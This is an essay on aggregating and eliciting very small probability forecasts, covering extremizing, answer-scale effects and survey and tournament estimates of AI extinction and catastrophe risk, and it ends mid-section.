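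*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed coin. Each sees one flip land heads, which doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, so each says 2/3. The pooled forecast should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but rise to 4/5 if they saw separate flips, because the second heads doubles the odds again, to 4:1. The forecasters report 2/3 either way, so no formula that uses only their reports can be right in both cases.

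Simple averaging doesn't add up forecasters' separate information in this way. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues compared many pooling methods on forecasts from geopolitical tournaments. They found that averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by canceling out noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also extract information scattered among the forecasters.

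### The formula

Extremizing is a crude way to add up scattered evidence. Let L be the average of the forecasters' log-odds, and let L₀ be the log-odds of a reference probability, ideally the one that everyone would have given before seeing any evidence of their own. The extremized forecast has log-odds of

L₀ + a(L − L₀).

If a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. Values above 1 move it away from the reference, and values below 1 move it closer. Neyman points out that if m forecasters have evidence that is independent given the outcome, the right value of a is m. If they all have the same evidence, it is 1. Real groups fall in between, and Neyman reports that a value of 2 worked well on tournament data.

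Many studies use 50% as the reference. Its log-odds are zero, so the formula reduces to raising the pooled odds to the power a, which is why a is called the exponent. With an exponent of 2, a pooled forecast of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, becomes odds of 1 to 16, or 5.9%.

### The tournament tests

Most of the evidence that extremizing works comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency sponsored. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that these tournaments collected more than a million forecasts on over 500 events.

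*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested the formula on 69 of these events, which more than 1,300 people had forecast. The exponents that worked best ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9. The essay *Aggregating forecasts* reports that the extremized forecasts had better Brier scores than the mean, the median and two more elaborate rules, but that the method's statistical assumptions were false for the real data. The case for the method therefore rests on its past performance rather than on a theory that would predict where else it should work.

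*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reviews further tests. A study of more than 2,000 participants in the same tournament also found that the best exponent was generally above 1, though it was sometimes below 1. Using that study's data, Baron and colleagues found that experts' forecasts needed less extremizing than other people's, and that medians needed less than means. Both results fit their explanation, since experts already have more of the evidence and medians avoid the distortion at the ends of the scale.

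The exponent is also an extra number to tune. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives this as a reason for skepticism, because an exponent that fits one set of questions may not suit the next.

All of this is weak evidence about probabilities below 1%. Even if each of the 69 events had had a probability of 1%, there would have been a 50% chance that none of them happened. The Brier score makes the problem worse because it barely changes when a small probability gets smaller. With an exponent of 2.5 and a reference of 50%, a forecast of 30% becomes 10.7%, which improves the Brier score by 0.078 if the event doesn't happen. The same exponent turns 1% into about one in 97,500, and the score improves by only 0.0001. One question at 30% therefore counts for as much as nearly 800 questions at 1%, so the exponent with the best average score is the one that suits the middle of the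 scale. Researchers could find that 2.5 is the best exponent for a whole tournament without learning whether a 1% forecast should have been one in 97,500.

### The reference point decides the direction

Moving a forecast toward whichever is nearer, 0% or 100%, makes sense only if 50% is the natural starting point. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain. Combining their evidence should raise the forecast, but a formula that moves forecasts away from 50% would lower it. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* likewise notes that extremizing, more precisely, means moving a forecast directly away from a prior probability.

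This matters much more for rare events. Suppose two forecasters both start from a base rate of 0.1%, and each learns a different fact that makes the event ten times more likely. Each reports about 1%. If the facts are independent, someone who knew both would say 9.1%. An analyst who saw only the two reports of 1% and extremized away from 50% would move the forecast toward zero, even though both forecasters had found evidence that the event was more likely than usual.

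Here is what the formula does to a pooled forecast of 1%:

| Reference probability | Result with exponent 1.5 | Result with exponent 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10% | 0.001% (one in 97,500) |
| 10% | 0.30% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 24% |
| 0.01% | 9.2% | 91% |

With an exponent of 2.5 and the same forecasts, changing the reference from 50% to 0.1% multiplies the final probability by about 24,000. For the extinction of 8 billion people, expected deaths rise from 82,000 to nearly 2 billion.

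Extremizing can also turn a floor into false precision. If everyone on Metaculus entered the minimum of 0.1%, extremizing with an exponent of 2.5 and a reference of 50% would give one in 31.5 million. That number would come from the website's limit and the analyst's exponent, and might be far from what any forecaster believed.

Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, propose a way to estimate the reference from the forecasters' own answers. Each person gives a probability and also predicts the group's average. Someone with no private evidence should expect the average to match their own forecast, while someone with strong evidence should expect it to be closer to the reference. Suppose people who say 80% predict an average of 78%, and people who say 60% predict 62%. On a straight line through those two points, the forecast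 and the predicted average are equal at 70%, which is the estimate of where everyone started. A pooled forecast of 60% should then be lowered, even though it is above 50%, because it is below 70%.

In a preliminary analysis of 910 tasks, this method gave better-calibrated forecasts than several alternatives. The tasks asked about scientific statements, US state capitals, art prices and the American football draft, so they were very different from one-in-a-thousand risks. The method also assumes that the forecasters shared a starting point, and estimating that point doesn't establish that it was sensible.

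### When forecasts should become less extreme

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, work out when a pooled forecast should move closer to the base rate. In their model, each expert has some private data and some data that all the experts have seen but the person combining the forecasts has not. If all the data are private, extremizing usually helps, because an average counts the experts' common starting point several times and extremizing removes the repeats. Shared data favor moving the forecast toward the base rate, because an average counts the same observation once for each expert.

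Their example with loans shows how this happens. Before any data arrive, a default could have any probability, so the starting forecast for the next loan is 50%. Two experts each see one loan privately, and both see a third.

1. The first expert reports 75%, which in this model means that both of the loans she saw defaulted.
2. The second expert reports 50%, which means that one of his loans defaulted and the other did not.
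3. The shared loan must have defaulted, because the first expert saw two defaults. The second expert's private loan is therefore the one that didn't.
4. Altogether there are three loans and two defaults, and the right forecast for the next loan is 60%.

The average of 75% and 50% is 62.5%, so the right answer is less extreme than the average. Averaging counts the shared default twice.

The researchers find that such cases become more common as more of the experts' data is shared, because the same number of reports is then based on fewer separate observations. In one version of the model, the forecast should sometimes become less extreme even when no data is shared. They also cite Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner, who found that extremizing does little for teams that share information well, such as superforecaster teams.

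Lichtendahl and colleagues then tested their approach on the predictions of three machine-learning models, using about a million mortgages, of which 8.5% defaulted, and 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. The best-fitting version moved the average away from the base rate about 80% of the time and made it less extreme in the rest. Its average log score was about 1% better than the simple average's on both datasets. An ordinary extremizing formula did almost as well, so the more careful theory added little where events were fairly common and data were plentiful.

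Individual forecasts may need to become less extreme too. Han and Budescu fitted exponents to forecasts that professionals gave the European Central Bank between 2001 and 2017, roughly 10,000 for each of three economic indicators. The median best exponent was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment. Han and Budescu fitted each exponent to a single person's forecast after the outcome was known, so an analyst can't use these figures to decide how to adjust a new pooled forecast. They do suggest that overconfidence is common even among professionals.

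Adding more people doesn't solve the problem of shared evidence. *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* shows that as a group grows, errors in the private evidence cancel out but errors in the shared evidence stay. Suppose a shared source points to 1%, private evidence averages 0.1%, and everyone gives the two equal weight. The mean forecast is then 0.55%, whether there are a hundred forecasters or a million.

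The design of a platform also affects how much its users' evidence overlaps. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* estimates that someone could reach Metaculus' top 100 within a few months by entering the community median on every question. Copied forecasts add no evidence, so a pool that contains many of them needs less extremizing than its size suggests. But the same paper finds that competition discourages people from sharing what they know, and that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open come with blank comments. When forecasters keep evidence to themselves, the pooled forecast needs more extremizing. An extremizing exponent that worked on one site may therefore be wrong for another, even if the questions are the same.

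### Should anyone extremize a forecast of AI catastrophe?

There is a reasonable case for moving a pooled forecast of AI catastrophe closer to zero. Crowds overestimate the probability of many unlikely events, and a few careless answers of 10% or 50% can dominate the average when most people say 0.1% or less. Knowledge about AI is also scattered across fields. A chip engineer may doubt that computing power will grow fast enough for a catastrophe, while a virologist doubts that AI could help someone build a pandemic weapon that works. If each allows for unknown dangers in the other's field, both will report higher probabilities than they would after a long conversation. The unadjusted pooled forecast would then overstate the risk, perhaps by a lot.

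Careless answers are a real problem, but using a median or a geometric mean largely solves it without any exponent. The argument from scattered knowledge could support either raising or lowering the probability. The engineer and the virologist may each know of a danger that the other has missed, in which case their combined evidence should raise it.

Much of the evidence about AI is also public. People who forecast AI risk tend to read the same papers, follow the same model releases and know each other's arguments. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament discussed the questions in teams before giving their final answers, a situation in which Tetlock and Gardner found little benefit from extremizing.

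The lack of an agreed base rate is a harder problem. With an exponent of 2.5 and a reference of 50%, the median superforecaster's 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 becomes about one in 1.1 million. But 50% is a strange reference for human extinction. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an extinction rate of up to 0.1% per century. With 0.1% as the reference, 0.38% becomes 2.8%. Others will object that centuries without advanced AI are weak evidence about a century with it, and will choose a different reference. Forecasts of extinction from AI are so far apart that the forecasters probably have no common reference, which the formula needs because it works by moving forecasts away from one.

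Organizers could try Peker and Wilkening's method, since forecasters already predict each other's answers under reciprocal scoring. This might reveal whether a group shares a starting point. The exponent would still be unknown, because nobody can fit it to catastrophes that have never happened.

The tournament results justify extremizing forecasts on questions like those in the tournaments, where outcomes arrive within months and analysts can check the exponent, but they don't justify it for AI catastrophe. Even an analyst who is fairly sure that 50% is the right reference should hesitate to extremize. Suppose the pooled forecast is 1%, the exponent is 2.5, and the analyst gives a 90% chance to 50% being the right reference and a 10% chance to 0.1%. The weighted average of the two extremized forecasts is 2.4%, more than twice the original 1%.

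## Experiments: how the answer scale changes the probability people give

Pooling rules take the numbers people enter as given, but those numbers depend partly on how people are asked for them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same group the same questions about extinction in two ways, and the second set of answers was more than half a million times lower.

### The same people, 2% and 1 in 30 million

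Alongside its 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates about many of the same risks, and they answered in percentages. Their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' median and the experts' median.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It first showed them the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

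| Question | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The 5% and the 1 in 30 million that some summaries compare are answers to different questions. For 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction implies 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million implies about 267. A 2% chance is 6,000 times one person's chance of dying by lightning, while 1 in 30 million is a hundredth of that person's chance.

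The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. People may have a steadier view of how dangerous AI is compared with other threats than of how likely any of these threats is to kill everyone.

The institute changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show what caused the drop. Percentages may have pushed the first answers up. Most people use whole percentages, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, so someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may type 1 or 2. In a "1 in X" field, the same person may think of the lottery and type a million. The examples may have pushed the second answers down, by reminding people how rare some familiar dangers are or by suggesting that the researchers expected tiny numbers. The order could matter too, because everyone had already answered in percentages, and a second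 request with a list of rare events may have looked like a hint that the first answer was too high.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute removed the rarest examples from the list and asked again. Several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or just wanted to say that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers look like censored reports, with the lowest probability on the list as the floor.

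The percentage answers are no easier to interpret. Karger recalled a podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In his paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist and then put the probability at perhaps 15%.

### Would experts and superforecasters move as far?

The effect is probably smaller among the tournament's participants. Most of the experts had a view about AI risk before anyone asked them for a number, and superforecasters use probabilities constantly. At least half of the superforecasters put AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001% or lower, so the percentage format didn't stop them from giving tiny numbers.

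But even a much smaller effect could change what the forecasts imply. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, the result would be about 1 in 263,000. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the new format on superforecasters or experts. He thought the public's answers should make people more cautious about relying on the tournament's figures, because the public had started from similar percentages.

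### Comparison risks and magnified scales

Psychologists had already tested whether showing people examples of other risks makes the answer scale matter less. A risk ladder lists familiar hazards in order of likelihood, so that people can place a new risk among them. In the three studies of *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), people estimated the likelihood of uncommon hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates. Seeing a ladder (in the first study) or a set of comparison risks (in the other two) did not weaken that effect, and it did not make people's numbers agree more closely with the ratings they gave the same risks on other scales.

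The comparison risks did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while estimates for more common hazards changed less. This suggests that both the examples and the "1 in X" format contributed to the drop in the institute's survey, but not how much each contributed. It also gives some support to the lower answers, because people who see no examples can badly overestimate rare hazards. But the studies don't show whether 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth than 2%, because an aid that corrects overestimates of familiar hazards might cause people to underestimate a new one.

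Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a given American will die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the true figure as about 1 in 50,000. It is much harder to reason this way about AI extinction, because nobody has data on how it compares with lightning.

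A magnified scale shows the usual line from 0% to 100%, plus an enlargement of the bottom end, to give people room to mark small probabilities as percentages. On an ordinary line ten centimeters long, 0.1% is a tenth of a millimeter from zero, too close to mark. On a second line of the same length that covers only 0% to 1%, it is a full centimeter from zero. One in a million is still only a hundredth of a millimeter from zero on the second line, so a single enlargement isn't enough for the smallest probabilities in the debate about AI.

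A logarithmic scale can also make room for very low risks. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* needed one to show people how their own risk compared with everyone else's, because so many people in the UK had a very low risk that a linear scale could not show the population realistically.

### Can people tell tiny probabilities apart?

A better scale is useful only if people have different small probabilities in mind. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, tested this with choices instead of estimates. They gave 519 people between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth ten cents per thousand, and asked them to choose between two gambles. In one condition, the riskier gamble carried a small chance of losing everything and the other carried none. People slightly preferred the safe one. In the other condition, both gambles could wipe them out, with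 a chance of 15 in 10,000 for the riskier one and 1 in 10,000 for the other. Most people in this condition chose the riskier gamble, which paid more when it didn't wipe them out.

The researchers had set the payoffs so that, in both conditions, the riskier gamble had a higher expected value than the other for anyone with fewer than 5,000 points and a lower expected value for anyone with more. Someone calculating expected value would therefore have switched at 5,000 points in both conditions. But people's choices hardly varied with how much they had to lose. Perfors and Van Dam conclude that people noticed whether there was any risk of ruin but mostly ignored how large that risk was. Nobody stood to lose more than 70 cents, so some may have thought the difference too small to bother with. The experiment also can't show how someone would do after hours of research on a single question.

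Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, says some supporters of the precautionary principle use this kind of evidence to argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a regulator should treat the lower forecast of a catastrophe as if it were the higher one. This would work like a floor at 0.001% that the regulator applies after the forecast is made. A commenter on Morris's post thought people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the reverse, because they rarely think about anything that improbable. If so, many of the forecasts are already too high, and the rule would raise the few that aren't.

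The institute wants to use experiments to find out whether forecasters can make such distinctions. Morris says it plans to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. By September 2024, the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment for the institute. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some ways of asking about low-probability events were producing more accurate answers than others. He had forecasts from only a few hundred people then, and said the team did not yet know what worked well.

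### How readers take small numbers

Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023), in *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, found that people trust estimates of low probabilities less than estimates of high ones, even when both come from the same source.

In a test on 201 doctors, a consultant says that early exercise shortens hospital stays by 1.8 days on average. The consultant then adds either that there is a 2.5% chance the true figure is at least 2.6 days, or that there is a 97.5% chance it is at least 1.1 days. Both statements could easily come from the same analysis. Each doctor rated both, and on average they found the 2.5% estimate 0.59 standard deviations less credible. The choice of statement also changed their willingness to recommend the exercises by 0.39 standard deviations. Some doctors saw versions that said "less than" instead of "at least", so the effect wasn't due to one wording.

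The effect was weaker but still present (0.28 standard deviations) when 389 policymakers rated statements about global warming that gave a 5% or a 95% chance. A similar test on 37 judges and 271 lawyers found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations. Neto and colleagues suggest that credibility is hard to judge, so people answer the easier question of whether the outcome is likely.

The lowest probability in these studies was 1%, and nobody knows whether the effect is stronger at one in a million. If it is, a forecaster who says 0.0001% may persuade fewer people than one who says 10%, even if the first has better evidence. Forecasters who care about their influence would then have a reason to report higher probabilities than they believe.

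The way a small number is written also matters. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* reports that people believed their personal risk figures more, and remembered them better, when the figures were whole numbers. Percentages below 1% can't be whole numbers, and *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises that frequencies may work better for them. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. Some readers take 1 in 700 to be a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number.

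Writing probabilities with the same denominator avoids this mistake. The survey medians for human extinction from AI become 20 million in a billion and 33 in a billion, so it is easy to see which is larger.

### Choosing an entry form

A percentage box is familiar and covers the whole range if it accepts enough decimals. But people who haven't thought about orders of magnitude tend to stop at 1%, and people who do use decimals can easily miscount the zeros. A platform could reduce both problems by restating each entry before accepting it. Someone who types 1% would see "10 million in a billion" and a few comparison risks, and could then change the number. The comparison risks should range from common to very rare, since people may treat the rarest one as the lowest acceptable answer.

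A "1 in X" field makes one in a million as easy to enter as one in a thousand. It is awkward for anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely, because an 80% probability is "1 in 1.25". Larger numbers also mean smaller risks, so the field needs the same translation as the percentage box. Using it only for AI extinction would be a mistake, because if other risks on the same site had a percentage box, readers might mistake a difference between the forms for a difference between the risks.

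A logarithmic slider lets people move between orders of magnitude without typing zeros, but the designer has to choose its endpoints. The middle of a slider that runs from one in ten billion to 100% is 1 in 100,000. If the slider starts at 0.1%, the middle is about 3.2%. People who have no idea may leave the marker near the middle, a risk that the risk-calculator study acknowledged for its own slider. The marker should therefore stay hidden until the forecaster clicks on the scale, and a box beside the scale should accept numbers outside its range.

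None of the existing experiments shows which form gives the most accurate forecasts. A study could test this by randomly assigning each person to use only a percentage box, a "1 in X" field, a logarithmic slider or a magnified scale. With one form per person, the order of the forms couldn't affect the answers. Within each group, some people would see no examples, some would see common events and some would see rare ones. Most questions would concern events with known frequencies between 10% and one in ten million, and the researchers would measure errors in log-odds.

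Such a study need not be very large. If answers within a group typically vary by a factor of 100 in either direction, about 63 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a tenfold difference between two groups. Testing all twelve combinations would take roughly 750 people. There are too few superforecasters and AI experts to fill all twelve groups, but the organizers could test the two most promising forms on them.

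It is harder to tell whether findings from lightning questions apply to AI questions. Karger points out that lightning deaths have a base rate and AI extinction doesn't. He proposes intermediate questions where the base rate is less relevant, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Researchers could also look for contradictions in people's answers about AI. Some people who enter 2% for AI extinction might say, when asked directly, that it is less likely than a given person's death by lightning. If one form produces far fewer such contradictions than the others, that would be a reason to prefer it, even for questions nobody can check.

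## Surveys and tournaments: the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 let people enter any percentage, including zero. Its results show how low people's forecasts go without a floor, and which forecasts a floor would have changed.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which gives his own estimates of the main threats to humanity, and the pandemic had made such threats hard to ignore. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger recalled that he and Tetlock had found no systematic survey of what large numbers of experts thought. In earlier estimates, "AI risk" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction, so the organizers spent about six months writing definitions.

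From June to October 2022, 169 people took part. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so she probably swapped the two numbers. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI. The others mostly worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

The tournament had four stages, during which participants wrote down forecasts with their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also summarized the arguments its members had made. The organizers gave prizes for persuasive reasoning and used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. These were the final medians:

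| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

These beliefs date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both groups underestimated AI progress over the next three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

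The two groups' median probabilities of extinction differ by 0.02 percentage points for 2030 and 2.62 points for 2100, so the absolute gap grows with time. But the ratio between the medians falls from 200 to about 8, so most of the disagreement about tiny probabilities concerns the near future.

The superforecasters' one-in-a-million forecast of extinction from AI by 2030 depends heavily on when they expected powerful AI. They gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work a human can, exists. If AI could cause extinction only after reaching that level, their forecast is a 1% chance of AGI multiplied by a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction if it arrives. Someone who kept the 1-in-10,000 figure but now gave AGI by 2030 a 50% chance would put extinction at 0.005%, which is 50 times the original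 forecast but still a twentieth of Metaculus' floor.

Over longer periods, superforecasters who assume AGI give probabilities well above the floor. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction by 2100. When the organizers told them in the survey to assume AGI by 2070, their median rose to 1%. Among the experts who answered the survey, the median rose from 2% to 6%.

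The teams' arguments also help explain why forecasters gave extinction much lower probabilities than catastrophe. Skeptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. This argument applies to extinction but not to the death of a tenth of humanity. Others replied that AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or technology nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once.

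### Four months of argument

Neither side persuaded the other. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for views they already held, on questions that would be settled too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

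Participants had more practical complaints. One commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that they had lost motivation because feedback often took more than a week, and that they never got to know their team of "mostly anonymous usernames". Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts who took part may also have been unusually worried about AI. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and existential risk is a common concern in that movement. The organizers' background material may have influenced them too. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%.

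The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later study with a smaller group and more discussion, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through their differences. The concerned side, all experts in relevant fields, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

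Karger told Luisa Rodriguez that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and understood each other's arguments, but hardly converged. The organizers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might resolve the disagreement. Participants expected the answer to the best of these to narrow a gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one.

The concerned side and the skeptics disagreed much less about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking. For the next thousand years, the organizers asked about a wider set of outcomes, including AI cutting the human population by half or more. The concerned side gave these a 40% chance and the skeptics 30%. Someone who gives a low probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 may therefore still think AI is quite likely to cause a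 disaster later.

### The spread behind a median

The highest superforecaster answer on extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Since no answer can exceed 100%, the lowest nonzero answer was at most about one in 100 billion. Some people entered exactly zero.

| Answer on AI extinction by 2100 | Probability | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI expert | 3% | −1.5 |
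| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | −2.4 |
| Median of the 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 0.088% | −3.1 |
| Level that at least a tenth of superforecasters did not exceed | 1 in 5 million | −6.7 |
| Lowest superforecaster answer above zero | 1 in 100 billion or less | −11 or lower |
| Zero | 0 | No position on the scale |

A chart from 0% to 100% would show all of these clumped at the left edge. But on the log-odds scale, the lowest nonzero answer is several times as far from the superforecasters' median as that median is from 50%.

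The AI experts' answers for 2100 were closer together. Most lay between 0.1% and near certainty, and two were far lower. Their answers for 2030, however, covered about ten orders of magnitude. Some of the spread in the tournament probably reflects carelessness, since one participant remembered people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. But a superforecaster who typed a decimal point and at least eight zeros presumably chose such a small number deliberately.

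A median shows almost none of this. The median of 88 answers depends only on the 44th and 45th when they are ranked by size. It would still be 0.38% whether the lowest 43 people had all said 0.3% or all said zero.

Confidence intervals around a median can also mislead readers. In the tournament's results for extinction from all causes by 2100, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval was only about twice the lower end. That interval measures how precisely the sample estimates the group's median, not how unsure each forecaster was or how much their forecasts differed.

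The medians for individual causes also need not sum to the median for all causes. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural hazards total about 0.47%, but their median for all causes was 1%. The organizers asked about the total separately, and the forecaster who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to another.

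The mean has the opposite weakness, because a few high answers can produce most of it. If 87 superforecasters had said zero and one had said 50%, the mean would have been 0.57%, which is higher than the group's actual median. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Someone who sees only the mean may think a typical researcher puts the probability at about one in six, when at least half said 5% or less.

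For the reasons given earlier, the mean can still be the right input for an expected-value calculation, but it poorly describes what most of the researchers believe. A report that gives both the mean and the median lets readers see the difference.

The reported probability can depend more on who is asked than on which average is used. The same paper reports a survey that put a similar question to the audience at a public event at Harvard. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI and existential risk, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. Their answers may also differ from the researchers' because the question was slightly different and AI had advanced a great deal in the two or more years between the surveys.

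### What experts said in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also questions a standing group. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts, who make forecasts about AI every month. The panel's ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and asked about AI catastrophe under different assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these expert medians:

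| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2030 figure is 12.5 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the later figures are five times as high. Many respondents reasoned that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some still doubted that a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

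The probability in each row is conditional on its scenario, so neither is an overall forecast. A reader who gives the rapid scenario a 3% chance and the slow one 97% gets a 0.11% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Only someone nearly certain of slow progress would get a probability below 0.1%.

The figures in the rapid row are close to those the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 (0.35%, 5% and 12%). The two groups are made up of different people, and the tournament didn't specify a rate of progress, so we can't infer from the similarity whether experts have changed their minds.

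The panel also forecast catastrophes of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the expert median for 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30% to AI. Some respondents gave AI a high share because they could hardly imagine a future catastrophe in which it played no part. Others considered nuclear war or a pandemic a substantial danger in its own right. Two people could therefore expect the same disasters but give different probabilities for an "AI catastrophe".

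### A lower bar for catastrophe

A study published in June 2026, summarized in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reported much higher probabilities. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. Between rounds, they could read each other's reasons and change their ratings. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Assuming practical and affordable safety measures, the experts lowered that figure to 12% but still put all 24 risks above 5%.

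The study used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, so these figures don't contradict the panel's 0.08%. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths. The study also counted damage of more than $100 billion and harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The FBI put US cybercrime losses at nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five such years would pass the financial threshold, although AI causes only part of those losses.

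The answer scale may have raised the numbers too. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who split it evenly would put 20% on catastrophe, very close to the highest figure in the study. The 24 results can't simply be combined. Eighteen independent risks at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the risks overlap and the experts never estimated the combined chance.

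The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used an even lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%. Assuming one happens by 2050, experts gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance over the next five years.

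### A 0.1% floor on the survey medians

If a website raises every answer below 0.1% to 0.1%, a group's median changes only if it was itself below 0.1%. Among the medians for AI extinction and catastrophe in the tournament and the panel, the floor would change five:

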